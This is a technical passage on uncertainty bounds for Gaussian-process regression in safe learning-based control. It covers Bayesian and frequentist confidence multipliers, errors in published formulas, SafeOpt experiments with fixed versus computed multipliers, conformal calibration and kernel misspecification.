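The engineer can compute L_μ from the fitted curve, whereas L_f concerns the unknown function. If physics does not supply it, the prior can. In one dimension, the result of Lederer and colleagues is that with probability at least 1 − δ_L the function has the Lipschitz constant

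L_f = s√(2 ln(2/δ_L)) + 12√6 · max{s, √(rL′)}.

Here s is the largest standard deviation that the slope of a prior draw has at any state, L′ is the Lipschitz constant of the slope's own covariance kernel, and r is the length of the interval. In the example, with δ_L = 0.001, L_f comes to about 81 per length-scale. That is a very cautious figure, given that the slope at any one state has a standard deviation of 1 per length-scale. It does little harm, because L_f enters only through the product L_f τ. With 10,000 grid points the product is 0.02. The remaining failure budget of 0.049 then gives β = 4.94, the same to two decimals as the full 0.05 would. The tube has a half-width of 4.94σ_N(x) plus roughly 0.03, and the probability spent on the Lipschitz constant has cost almost nothing. (It remains a probability over prior draws before any data, with the consequences described earlier.)

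The method requires a kernel whose draws have bounded slopes. The formula for L_f assumes that the kernel has continuous partial derivatives up to fourth order, as the squared-exponential kernel does. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel, exp(−|x − x′|), does not meet this condition, and its draws are continuous but, as Srinivas and colleagues point out, almost nowhere differentiable.

### Fixed functions

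If f is a fixed function, there is no posterior probability to put on a grid. The proof starts instead from the earlier split of the error into bias and noise:

μ_N(x) − f(x) = [w(x)ᵀf_X − f(x)] + w(x)ᵀε.

Here w(x) again holds the regression weights and f_X the true values at the training inputs.

The norm bound takes care of the bias. In an RKHS, the value f(x) equals the inner product of f with the kernel bump k(·, x). The bias is therefore the inner product of f with the function Σ w_i(x) k(·, x_i) − k(·, x), and its size is at most ‖f‖ times the norm of that function. Multiplying out the squared norm gives σ_N²(x) − λ‖w(x)‖², so

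|bias| ≤ B√(σ_N²(x) − λ‖w(x)‖²) ≤ Bσ_N(x).

This holds for every data set, with no probability involved.

For the noise part, a similar inequality separates the state from the measurement errors. Fiedler and colleagues write it as

|w(x)ᵀε| ≤ (σ_N(x)/√λ) · S, where S² = εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε.

S does not depend on x, so a single bound on S covers every state, and the proof needs neither a grid nor a Lipschitz constant.

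The remaining task is to limit a single random number. The difficulty is that K may be random as well, if the laboratory chose its inputs in the light of earlier readings. A self-normalised inequality deals with this by comparing the noise with a scale computed from the same inputs. It has a short proof. Take any fixed function g and define

L(g) = exp( Σ g(x_i)ε_i/R − ½ Σ g(x_i)² ).

Because the errors are R-sub-Gaussian given the past, each measurement multiplies L(g) by a factor whose mean is at most 1. L(g) therefore has mean at most 1, and so does any average of L(g) over different functions g. Averaging over draws of g from a Gaussian process with kernel k/λ gives

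exp(S²/2R²) / √det(I + K/λ).

A nonnegative variable with mean at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms, and using 2γ = ln det(I + K/λ), we get

S² ≤ R²(2γ + 2 ln(1/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

The Gaussian process serves here only as a device for averaging, and the true f stays fixed. (The inequality also holds at all sample sizes together, which matters for a plant that keeps learning.)

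Adding the two parts gives the multiplier

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(2γ + 2 ln(1/δ)).

For the running example, the multiplier is 2 + √(10 + 5.99), or 6.0. At a single state, with normal noise and inputs fixed in advance, the same split would give at most 2 + 1.96 = 3.96. Covering every state and allowing inputs to depend on earlier readings adds about 2.

The formula still gives a larger multiplier than necessary. For the single unknown number θ with |θ| ≤ 2 and one measurement, the exact calculation gave a multiplier of 2.58 for 95 percent coverage, while the formula, with γ = ½ ln 2, gives 4.59. Part of the excess comes from adding the largest bias to the largest noise part. The sharper of the two limits on the bias shows that these cannot occur together, because when noise makes up most of σ_N², little of it is left for bias.

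### Differences between printed versions

An engineer who looks up this multiplier will find several forms that disagree. Fiedler and colleagues, in 2021, printed the noise part as

R√(ln det(K + λ̄I) − 2 ln δ), with λ̄ = max{1, λ}.

The printed formula omits the factor 1/√λ, although the proof's inequality for the noise part contains it. The omission only makes the tube wider than necessary when λ is above 1, but it makes the tube narrower than the proof supports when λ is below 1. For example, if good sensors have a noise standard deviation of 0.01 on the kernel's scale and the engineer sets λ to the matching variance of 0.0001, the missing factor is 100. The formula then makes the noise part 100 times smaller than the proof requires.

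Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, restored the factor. They also traced a slightly better multiplier to a theorem and a remark in Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis of 2013, and noted that machine-learning researchers have seldom used it. But they print it as

(R/√λ) · √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ)),

without a square root on the determinant. That doubles the contribution of the information gain, and in the example it turns 6.0 into 7.1. The mistake is on the safe side, and the next line of their paper gives it away, because the equality there holds only if the square root is present. Jagdt and colleagues print the multiplier with both the square root and the factor 1/√λ.

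The short proof above also produces both. An issuer should still check the formula and its conditions against the original, which is Theorem 3.11 and Remark 3.13 of the thesis, according to the 2024 paper. It also helps to test the code with λ = 0.25 and R = 0.5. The factor R/√λ is then 1, so code that omits the division by √λ will return half the correct noise part.

Approximate regression changes the formula again. Jagdt and colleagues replace the kernel with a finite list of sine and cosine features, so the model cannot represent part of f. They add a term to β for how that part affects the fit at the training inputs, and separately widen the tube at x by the size of that part at x.

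### Other multipliers for a fixed function

The first such multiplier came from Srinivas and colleagues, whose Theorem 6 gives

β = √(2‖f‖² + 300γ ln³(t/δ))

after about t measurements. For the example it is roughly 700. Since the norm bound already confines f to the range from −2 to 2, a tube of half-width 700σ_N(x) says nothing new until σ_N(x) falls below 0.003. Even if the multiplier stayed at 700, that would take more than 100,000 measurements at one state.

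The multiplier is so large because the proof follows the error of the posterior mean from one measurement to the next and applies an inequality for sums of bounded random steps. The constants are also larger than the proof requires. Its conditions on β would allow a multiplier of about 88 in the example, which is still useless for control. Srinivas and colleagues wanted to know how the loss of reward grows with time, and constants matter little for that.

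Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, brought the number down to a practical size with a self-normalised inequality for functions with infinitely many coefficients. Their multiplier is

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

With γ = 5, the multiplier is 6.2. However, the γ in the bound is the largest gain that any choice of inputs could produce, while the example's gain of 5 is for the inputs actually measured. If the largest gain were at its upper limit of 17.3, the multiplier would be 8.5. The bound also requires λ to be at least 1, so it omits the factor 1/√λ.

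The main step Fiedler and colleagues took in 2021 was to use the realised gain. A bandit theorist wants a guarantee before the first measurement and so has to allow for the worst inputs. A control engineer builds the tube once the measurements are available and can compute the determinant from the actual kernel matrix, but cannot say in advance how wide the tube will be.

If the inputs are independent of the noise, as on a grid that the laboratory fixed beforehand, Fiedler and colleagues offer an alternative that needs no determinant. They limit the length of the whole error vector ε and get the half-width

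Bσ_N(x) + R‖w(x)‖ · √(N + 2√(N ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

In the example the last square root equals 8.97. Where data are plentiful, ‖w(x)‖ is close to σ_N(x), so the tube's half-width is almost 11σ_N(x). Far from the data the weights vanish and the half-width approaches 2σ_N(x). This tube is as wide as the one with the multiplier of 6.0 where noise accounts for about a fifth of the posterior variance. An engineer can compute both tubes with δ/2 in place of δ and use the narrower one at each state, which raises the multiplier of 6.0 only to 6.2.

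For inputs fixed in advance, a grid works for a fixed function too. At a single state, w(x)ᵀε is sub-Gaussian with constant R‖w(x)‖. A union bound over M grid points, combined with the sharper limit on the bias, gives the multiplier

√(B² + (2R²/λ) ln(2M/δ)),

which is 5.0 for 1,000 points, plus a small allowance for the gaps between them. In one dimension this is better than 6.0. The advantage disappears as the number of dimensions, and with it M, grows.

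| Bound | What is random | Multiplier in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution at one state | f | 1.96 |
| Union over 1,000 grid points | f | 4.45 |
| Lederer and colleagues, 10,000 grid points | f | 4.94, plus about 0.03 |
| Union over 1,000 grid points, inputs fixed in advance | noise | 5.0, plus a small allowance |
| Self-normalised bound with the realised gain | noise | 6.0 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | noise | 6.2 to 8.5 |
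| Fiedler and colleagues, inputs independent of the noise | noise | 2 to 11, depending on the state |
| Srinivas and colleagues, Theorem 6 | noise | about 700 |

For inputs that may depend on earlier readings, the self-normalised bound with the realised gain is the smallest of these. Jagdt and colleagues still used it as the standard of comparison for exact regression in 2026, and described bounds that depend on the data as typically less conservative than those based on the largest gain. However, the grid gives a tighter bound for fixed inputs and a one-dimensional state, and the one-number case shows that the formula can give a value nearly twice as large as necessary.

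The Bayesian multipliers in the table are smaller than 6.0, but they come with a different guarantee, which does not cover a fixed f of norm 2.

### The bound in simulation

Fiedler and colleagues ran simulations that show how cautious the frequentist bound is for a whole function. They generated 50 functions of norm 2 on the interval from −1 to 1 and drew 10,000 data sets for each function. Each data set had 50 inputs, spread at random over the interval, and normal measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The regression used the same kernel that generated the functions, with a length-scale of 0.2 and λ = 0.5. A data set counted as a failure if the function left the tube at any of 1,000 evenly spaced points, so the simulations tested uniform coverage.

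| Failure budget δ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean multiplier, squared-exponential kernel | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.67 | 4.88 |
| Mean multiplier, Matérn kernel | 4.33 | 4.57 | 4.78 | 4.98 |

The Matérn kernel is a common choice for rougher functions. None of the 500,000 data sets for either kernel produced a failure at any of the four levels. At δ = 0.1, the theorem allows 1,000 failures in the 10,000 data sets for each function. Observing none puts the failure rate for a given function below 0.03 percent at 95 percent confidence. At δ = 0.0001, the theorem allows only one failure in 10,000, so the experiment is too small to show whether the actual failure rate is lower than that.

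These multipliers are also smaller than the theory requires. They fit the 2021 formula, without the factor 1/√λ. With the factor, the value 4.88 would be impossible, because it would require a determinant that is at least 1 to have a negative logarithm. For λ = 0.5, the correct multipliers would be at least 5.1 at δ = 0.1 and 6.1 at δ = 0.0001. The experiment therefore tested narrower tubes than the proof supports. They still held every time, which is further evidence that the correct bound is conservative for functions like these.

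The qualification about the functions matters because, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, a frequentist bound has to hold for the least favourable function of norm 2, which random generation may never produce. They built the test functions by adding between 5 and 200 kernel bumps with random weights. When they instead combined functions from an orthonormal basis of the RKHS, the resulting functions had the same norm but visibly sharper turns. With multipliers cut to near 2, the squared-exponential tubes failed far more often than 1 percent of the time, and most often on the functions with sharper turns.

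### What moves the multiplier

In the table from the simulations, cutting the failure budget δ by a factor of 1,000 raises the multiplier by only 16 percent. The effect is small because δ enters the formula through the square root of a logarithm, alongside an information gain that is usually larger. The assumed constants B and R affect the multiplier much more directly. The following changes to the running example start from β = 6.0 and leave everything else the same.

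| Change | New multiplier |
|---|---|
| δ from 0.05 to 0.01 | 6.4 |
| δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 | 7.3 |
| γ from 5 to 10 | 7.1 |
| B from 2 to 4 | 8.0 |
| R from 1 to 2 | 10.0 |

γ is the one quantity in this table that the engineer can calculate from the inputs, the kernel and λ, but choosing the kernel's length-scale still takes judgement. A longer length-scale makes the measurements more alike and lowers γ, but the same function then has a larger norm, so the certificate may need a larger B.

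Multipliers are comparable only at the same λ. With 50 measurements at a single input, B = 2 and R = 1, raising λ from 1 to 4 lowers β from 5.2 to 3.5. But it nearly doubles σ_N at that input, so the half-width of the tube, βσ_N, grows from 0.72 to 0.94. Someone judging a certificate should look at βσ_N and not at β alone.

The calculation can also run in reverse, from a given tube to the level that it supports. If the engineer has fixed β, the guaranteed level is

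1 − exp(γ − λ(β − B)²/2R²),

or zero if this is negative. With β = 6.0 and the assumptions of the example, it is 95 percent. If the norm of f is 2.5 instead of 2, it drops to 67 percent. If the noise constant is 1.25 instead of 1, it drops to 11 percent, and if the norm is 4, the theorem guarantees nothing. The actual coverage may be far higher, as the simulations suggest, but the certificate can't claim it. A stricter stated level offers little protection against such errors. An engineer who widens the tube to β = 7.3 can print 99.99 percent on the certificate, and if the norm is 4, the guarantee behind that figure is 42 percent.

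## Multipliers fixed by hand and multipliers calibrated on held-out data

Many engineers who rely on an error tube set the multiplier β to 2, 3 or 4 instead of computing it. Fiedler and colleagues (2024) list the values used in earlier work. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2016), who tuned a quadrotor's controller, and Turchetta and colleagues (2016) used 2. Helwa and colleagues (2019) and Baumann and colleagues (2021) used 3, and Sukhija and colleagues (2022) used 4. Most of this work builds on SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015 for optimising a system without ever trying an unsafe setting. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that took β from a theorem. They count a 2019 paper by Koller and colleagues, who built SafeMPC, among those that used a rule of thumb.

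Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suspect that the theorems led people to fix the multiplier by hand. The bound of Srinivas and colleagues has such large constants that it gave a multiplier of about 700 in the running example, and its successor, by Chowdhury and Gopalan, can be difficult to evaluate. Hand-fixed multipliers also worked in practice, with several groups reporting success on real robots.

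### What a constant certifies in the example

For these constants too, we can work backwards from a given tube to the level it guarantees. The table below gives the results for the plant with B = 2 and γ = 5.

| Multiplier | Credible level at one state | Credible level at 1,000 grid points together | Guaranteed coverage for every f of norm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.4% | none | none |
| 3 | 99.7% | none | none |
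| 4 | 99.99% | 93.7% | none |

"None" means that the bound gives zero, though the true figure may be higher. On the Bayesian reading, 4 is a reasonable choice for a one-dimensional state if f is a draw from the prior. On the frequentist reading, all three constants are too small, because the computed multiplier is 6.0, of which 2 covers the bias and 4.0 the noise. A multiplier of 2 equals B and leaves no allowance for noise. A multiplier of 4 covers the noise but not the bias, so it supports 95 percent only if f is zero everywhere.

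The computed multiplier is conservative, but a multiplier of 2 can still be too small. At a state where noise makes up a fifth of the posterior variance, with normal errors and inputs fixed in advance, the least favourable function of norm 2 gives a bias of 2√0.8 = 1.79 posterior standard deviations. The tube extends 2 posterior standard deviations either side of the mean, so a noise error of more than 0.21 in the direction of the bias puts f outside it. The noise error has a standard deviation of √0.2 = 0.45 on the same scale, so this happens in 32 percent of data sets at this state alone.

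### SafeOpt with a multiplier of 2

Fiedler and colleagues measured how often such failures occur for functions not chosen to cause them. They generated 100 functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with norm 10, from the squared-exponential kernel with a length-scale of about 0.14. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 readings, with normal errors of variance 0.01. The regression used the same kernel, so only the multiplier, which they set to 2, was wrong. On average, the function left the tube in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

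They report this figure with a standard deviation of 3,882 but don't say what varies. Only differences in failure rate between the 100 functions can explain that value. If every function had the same failure rate of 27 percent, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 45. If the deviation described single data sets, each scored as 0 or 10,000, the reported average would make it 4,453. With a spread as wide as 3,882, at least 70 of the functions must have had failure rates below 20 percent or above 80 percent, so the average of 27 percent describes hardly any of them.

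The design of the test probably explains the split. The training inputs came from the interval from 0 to 1, but the check covered inputs from −2 to 2. More than a few length-scales from the data, the tube is the prior's band, which contains function values from −2 to 2. A function of norm 10 can reach values up to 10, and if it exceeds 2 somewhere in the unmeasured stretch, it leaves the tube in every data set. A computed multiplier would be at least 10, enough to contain any such function there. The experiment therefore mostly shows the effect of fixing the multiplier without accounting for the norm, and its results would look less dramatic if the data covered the whole input interval.

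A second experiment tested whether the violations matter to an algorithm that uses the tube. SafeOpt looks for the setting with the highest performance f(x), for example among possible controller gains, and must never try a setting with performance below a threshold h. It starts from a setting known to be safe. A new setting x′ joins the safe set if some safe x satisfies

μ(x) − βσ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

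where d is the distance between the two settings and L is a known limit on how steep f can be. Among the safe settings that could be the best or could enlarge the safe set, the algorithm tries the one where the tube is widest, updates the regression and repeats. Nothing except the tube and L keeps it from an unsafe setting.

Fiedler and colleagues set h slightly below each function's average value and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times per function. With a multiplier of 2, SafeOpt made unsafe queries in 2,862 of the runs on one function. Their summary table shows that this was the worst result among 100 functions and that the average was much lower. The table's other rows use a multiplier computed with δ = 0.01 and various values of the norm bound B.

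| Multiplier | Runs that never start | Unsafe runs, average function | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Computed, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Computed, B = 10 (the true norm) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Computed, B = 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |

Final performance is the height of the chosen setting above h, as a share of the best possible height.

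With the true norm, SafeOpt made no unsafe queries, although δ = 0.01 would have permitted 100 unsafe runs per function. But almost a third of the runs never got past their starting point, because the tube was too wide for any new setting to count as safe. Fiedler and colleagues describe computed tubes as often not much larger than those from the usual heuristics, and this held for the functions of norm 2 in their 2021 simulations, where the multipliers were between 4 and 5. For a function of norm 10, the computed multiplier is more than five times the customary 2, so an engineer who needs the robot to try new settings still has a reason to prefer the constant.

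The average over functions is the wrong column to read, because a plant has only one f. In the row for B = 2.5, the average failure rate is 0.86 percent, within the budget of 1 percent, so a tester who pooled all the runs would pass the algorithm even though the failure rate for the worst of these functions was 13 times the budget.

### The case for a constant

Some authors still defend fixed multipliers. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) present a method for robots that explore unknown ground or push unknown objects while their own movements are partly random. They acknowledge that the guarantee comes from a scheduled multiplier, but write that a fixed one "is sufficient", citing two earlier papers on safe exploration. They later add that a fixed value "of sufficient magnitude" can maintain safety in practice.

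Their results allow a test of that claim. In 80 simulated trials on a grid, the robot never entered an unsafe state, while a method that ignored the randomness in its movements did so in 65 percent of trials. In continuous space, with 425 runs per method, the fixed multiplier led to safety violations in 6.8 percent of runs (29). A variant that lowers the multiplier by 1 percent whenever the robot has nowhere left to go, down to a minimum of 1.45, reached the goal more often but violated safety in 9.9 percent of runs. The method that ignored the randomness failed in about half. A physical robot arm also moved between weighted crisp tubes in two arrangements without tipping any too far.

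These are good results for an exploration method, and they suggest that the choice of multiplier mattered less than modelling the random movements. But they don't show that a constant suffices for a certificate. The 6.8 percent failure rate exceeds the 5 percent that a 95 percent certificate would allow, and Shinde and colleagues attribute the violations mainly to poorly chosen kernel parameters. Whether a constant is sufficient therefore depends on having a kernel that suits the ground, which the robot doesn't know in advance. A theorem couldn't have supplied a valid multiplier in this test either, because the simulated hazard drops abruptly to zero beyond a cut-off radius, and a function with a jump has no finite norm under the squared-exponential kernel they used.

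A more careful defence is that an engineer can tune the constant. Suppose an engineer runs the plant with β = 2, sees it leave the safe set, raises β to 3, and then records many runs without incident. Those runs are evidence about this plant, and they require no assumption about a prior or a norm. They support a statement about how often further runs will fail with the same controller, the same starting states and a similar amount of training data. They don't support the statement that the tube contains f, because a plant can stay safe for long periods with f outside the tube. If the engineer later moves the plant to a new task and keeps β = 3, the earlier runs are not evidence about how often it will fail there.

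Where no failure is allowed, the engineer can't tune the multiplier on the plant, because a multiplier of 2 is revealed to be too small only when the plant becomes unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues make this point about SafeOpt, whose safety requirement applies from the first query. They decline to compare their version with tuned ones because, they argue, an algorithm preceded by trial and error solves a different problem. Taking a constant from earlier projects avoids the trial runs but relies on a judgement that the new plant resembles the old ones, and the certificate should state that judgement. Tuning in a simulator is harmless, but what it shows about the plant depends on how well the simulator reproduces f, the part of the dynamics that the engineer had to learn from data.

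### Split conformal calibration

An engineer can use held-out data to choose β with a guarantee and without failures. The standard method is split conformal prediction, in which the engineer fits the model on one part of the data and measures the size of its errors on the rest.

Suppose that the engineer has 19 further readings from the plant and keeps them out of the regression. For each one, the score is the size of the error in units of the predicted standard deviation, |y − μ_N(x)|/σ_N(x). Let the scores, in order, be

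0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.1, 2.4, 2.9, 3.7.

Suppose a twentieth reading is exchangeable with the other 19, meaning that every ordering of the twenty was equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank, so it is the largest with probability 1/20. If β is 3.7, the largest of the first 19 scores, the band μ_N(x) ± βσ_N(x) therefore contains the new reading with probability at least 95 percent. For 90 percent, the engineer can use the second-largest score, β = 2.9. With n held-out readings and a failure budget δ, the engineer takes the score whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With fewer than 19 readings, that rank exceeds n when δ = 0.05, so the rule gives no finite multiplier for 95 percent.

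The argument needs no prior or norm bound, and the noise can have any distribution. If the kernel is wrong, the scores are large and the band gets wider, but the 95 percent probability stays correct. This is a considerable advantage over every multiplier discussed so far, but the guarantee is weaker.

The calibrated guarantee applies to a new reading, which includes measurement noise, so a band that contains 95 percent of new readings could miss f more than 5 percent of the time. If the noise is as likely to be positive as negative, it has at most an even chance of bringing the reading back inside the band when f lies outside. The band therefore misses f at most twice as often as it misses a reading, which means it contains f at 90 percent or more of the inputs.

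The probability is also over the draw of the calibration data. If the readings are independent, a band set by the largest of 19 calibration scores contains 95 percent of future readings on average over repeated calibrations. But any single set of 19 has a 13.5 percent chance (0.9¹⁹) of producing a band that contains less than 90 percent. A 95 percent band calibrated on 999 readings nearly always contains between 93 and 97 percent. An issuer with a small calibration set should therefore not say that the band contains 95 percent of future readings.

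Averaging over inputs is a more serious problem for safety. *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (Capone, Hirche and Pleiss, 2023) defines a calibrated model by a probability over an input and a reading drawn jointly from the data distribution. (The paper's δ is the level, not the failure probability.) Like Wahba's average over data points, this probability can be 95 percent even if the band misses every reading at high speed, as long as high speeds are rare in the data.

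Capone and colleagues address a different weakness of the basic method, that one multiplier stretches the band by the same factor everywhere. In their illustration, the ordinary 95 percent band contains less than 80 percent of the data, yet is far too wide in places. They keep the posterior mean but replace σ_N with a width computed from a second Gaussian process, which has its own kernel parameters. They choose those parameters to make the band as narrow as possible on the held-out data while still containing the required share of them. Because the same held-out data now shape the band and set its level, the ranking argument no longer applies directly, and the proof of calibration needs its own assumptions. For control, the method gives narrower tubes at a given level, which is still an average.

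### When the controller moves the system to new states

Exchangeability fails when the certified controller takes the plant to different states from those in the calibration data. Suppose, for example, that 95 percent of the calibration readings came from low speeds and 5 percent from high speeds, and that the calibrated band contains 98 percent of readings at low speeds but only 38 percent at high speeds. The average coverage is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.38 = 0.95, as intended. If the new controller spends half its time at high speeds, the average coverage falls to 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.68, even though the plant and the band are unchanged.

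This shift is hard to avoid in the applications that need certificates most. Engineers record the first data with a cautious controller, then learn f so that a better controller can operate beyond the states in that data. An exploring controller increases the shift because it deliberately visits new states. A Gaussian process widens its band away from the training data, which helps if the kernel is right. But this means the engineer is relying on the kernel again outside the calibrated region, and the conformal guarantee was attractive because it didn't depend on the kernel.

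One remedy is to calibrate on whole runs, scoring each run by its largest standardised error at any step. A tube whose multiplier is the largest score from 19 runs contains the whole of a twentieth run with probability 95 percent. This removes the averaging over states within a run, but it requires all twenty runs to come from the same controller. The controller in a certificate plans with the tube, so changing β changes the controller and the states the plant visits. The engineer therefore has to fix β and the controller before recording the 19 runs. If one of their scores exceeds β, the engineer can't simply raise β to match and keep the 95 percent probability.

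An engineer who lacks enough real data can calibrate the multiplier on simulated draws from the posterior, as in the variant by Oh and colleagues. If each draw is a whole function, the ranking argument gives a uniform bound. The engineer draws 19 functions from the posterior, finds the largest value of |g(x) − μ_N(x)|/σ_N(x) over all states for each draw g, and takes the largest of the 19 as β. If the true f is a draw from the same posterior, it stays inside the tube everywhere with probability 95 percent. This bound doesn't depend on which states the controller visits, and the multiplier reflects the correlations between states, which the union bound ignores. But the 95 percent is now a Bayesian probability. The simulated functions are exchangeable with f only if the prior and the noise model are right, so the calibration can't reveal errors in either.

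### Rescaling σ_N on a validation split

In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (May 2026), Tonini and colleagues try to combine held-out data with the theoretical multiplier of Chowdhury and Gopalan. They look for a factor γ* ≥ 1, unrelated to the information gain, for which the band μ ± 1.96√γ* σ contains at least 95 percent of a validation set. The controller keeps the theoretical multiplier but plans with √γ* σ in place of σ. They state that this preserves the guarantee as long as the calibration uses held-out data and takes place only between runs.

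That is true in a narrow sense. Because √γ* is never below 1, the rescaling can only widen the tube, and a valid tube stays valid when widened. But the certificate needs the calibration only when the theorem's assumptions fail, and a wider tube doesn't make them true. In the running example, a factor of 1.5 would raise the effective multiplier from 6.0 to 9.0, enough for functions with norm up to 5. A validation set in which 95 percent of readings lie inside a band gives no information about whether the norm of f is below 5.

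The step from 1.96 to the larger multiplier is also unsupported, because the held-out data fix only one point on the distribution of errors. Beyond that point, the step assumes that the errors have normal tails. Suppose 96 percent of the validation errors are within 1.96σ and the remaining 4 percent are at 10σ. The check passes with γ* = 1, but a tube with the multiplier 6.0 does not contain the plant at those 4 percent of points, although its theoretical level is 95 percent for all states together.

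The paper's measurements show that the correction can be large. On a simulated system with two state variables, nominal 95 percent intervals from the squared-exponential kernel contained only 34 percent of test points. If the errors were normal, that coverage would imply a standard deviation of about 4.5σ. During exploration, coverage was 37 percent in the first three rounds and 100 percent from the fourth round on, when the model had 1,000 training points. Tonini and colleagues warn that certificates may be unreliable when coverage is this low, and recommend rescaling or a larger multiplier.

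They also report no safety violation in any of the twelve rounds. In the first three, a tube without rescaling would almost certainly not have contained the unknown dynamics everywhere, so the lack of violations in those rounds is not evidence that the tube was valid.

The multipliers in the experiments don't appear to come from the stated formula either. The first system uses β = 2.5373, which equals √(2 ln 25), for all twelve rounds, although the formula depends on the information gain and the training set grows from 100 points to 3,400. The second system, a process with three water tanks, uses β = 2.797 at a risk level of 0.06. This equals √(2 ln(3/0.06)), the union bound for three quantities at a single state. If the number was computed that way, it belongs to the Bayesian reading, holds only pointwise, and makes no allowance for a norm.

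Finally, the validation data have to resemble the states the controller will visit next. The controller steers toward informative states, and the certified region grows as the model improves, so a validation set from earlier rounds under-represents states at the region's edge. The pseudocode also has an option to update γ* every few steps during a run, which contradicts the condition that calibration happen only between runs. An engineer who adopts the scheme should disable that option and report the theoretical level, with its assumptions, separately from the held-out coverage, with a description of where the validation data came from.

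## Checking the prior: kernel, hyperparameters and the norm bound

Every multiplier that comes from a theorem depends on choices the engineer makes before looking at the data. On the Bayesian reading, the engineer chooses the whole prior, including its length-scale and variance. On the frequentist reading, the engineer chooses a kernel and a norm bound B, which has no meaning until the kernel is fixed because the kernel defines the norm. Someone judging the certificate has to ask about the kernel on either reading, and also about B on the frequentist one.

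### Length-scales that are too long or too short

A single error-free observation shows how a wrong length-scale affects the Bayesian interpretation. Suppose the regression uses a squared-exponential kernel whose length-scale is 2.5 times the true one, and predicts f at an input one true length-scale away from the observation. The true correlation between the values of f at the two inputs is 0.61, but the regression uses 0.92 and so gives the observation too much weight. Its posterior standard deviation is 0.38, while the actual error has a standard deviation of 0.86. The nominal 95 percent interval therefore contains f for only 62 percent of draws from the true prior. If the two length-scales swap roles, so that the assumed one is too short, the interval at the same distance contains f for 99.8 percent of draws.

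The frequentist bound has the same asymmetry. In one dimension, the squared norm of f under a squared-exponential kernel with length-scale ℓ is proportional to

(1/ℓ) ∫ |f̂(ω)|² exp(ℓ²ω²/2) dω,

where f̂ is the Fourier transform of f and ω a frequency. A shorter ℓ puts less weight on high frequencies, so every function with a finite norm under the true kernel also has a finite norm under the shorter one. A longer ℓ raises that weight exponentially, and the integral can diverge. A single bump exp(−x²/2ℓ²), for example, has an infinite norm under any squared-exponential kernel whose length-scale is at least √2 times as long.

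Fiedler and colleagues slightly overstated their result in 2021 when they concluded that their theorem "holds true without change" with an underestimated length-scale. Their argument requires that no function's norm grows when a kernel with the shorter length-scale replaces the true one, but the factor 1/ℓ makes some norms grow. For example, if two inputs have similarity 0.9 under the true kernel, the smoothest function that equals 1 at both has norm 1.03. Halving the length-scale lowers the similarity to 0.66, and every function that equals 1 at both inputs then has a norm of at least 1.10.

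The formula also limits the norm's growth to a factor of √(true length-scale / assumed length-scale) per input dimension. The bound therefore remains valid if the engineer enlarges B by the combined factor. In the running example, if the assumed length-scale is half the true one, the engineer would increase B from 2 to 2.83, which raises the multiplier from 6.0 to 6.8. If the engineer leaves B at 2, the guaranteed level could be as low as 3 percent.

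### The test with a misspecified kernel

Fiedler and colleagues tested length-scales that were too short and too long, using the same set-up as in their simulations with a correct kernel (50 functions, each with 10,000 data sets). When the true length-scale was 0.5 and the regression used 0.2, no function ever left the tube. When the true length-scale was 0.2 and the regression used 0.5, some functions left the tube more often than the failure budget δ allows.

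| Failure budget δ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean multiplier | 3.88 | 4.16 | 4.41 | 4.64 |
| Functions that left the tube too often, out of 50 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 13 |

The count rises from left to right because the allowance falls from 1,000 failures per function to one, while the tube widens by only 20 percent. The multipliers are also smaller than the 4.20 to 4.88 that the correct kernel gave, because a longer length-scale lowers the information gain. The mistaken assumption therefore narrows the tube when it should be wider.

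As in the simulations with a correct kernel, the multipliers lack the factor 1/√λ. With it, they would be at least 4.7 at δ = 0.1 and 5.7 at δ = 0.0001, and some of the violations might disappear. The theorem still wouldn't apply, because every test function has an infinite norm under the assumed kernel, so no value of B is large enough.

Fiedler and colleagues found violations only for functions they built from an orthonormal basis of the RKHS. When they used the more common method of summing kernel functions with random weights, no function left the tube too often at any of the four levels. A tester using only the common method would have concluded that the wrong length-scale did no harm. Simulated coverage is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the test functions include ones with sharp turns.

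A wrong length-scale also led to unsafe actions in the SafeOpt experiments that Fiedler and colleagues published in 2024. They used a Matérn kernel with a length-scale four times too long and a multiplier computed for δ = 0.01. They report safety violations in 12.57 percent of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 percent) for the worst function. These figures are inconsistent, because an average can't exceed the worst case, but both are far above the permitted 1 percent.

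### A bound that allows for the wrong kernel

Fiedler and colleagues also proved a robust version of their 2021 bound. Let ε̃ be the largest difference between the assumed kernel and the true one at any pair of inputs. If f has norm at most B under the true kernel, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the measurement noise, f stays within

β̃ √(σ_N²(x) + S_N²(x)) + C_N(x)‖y‖

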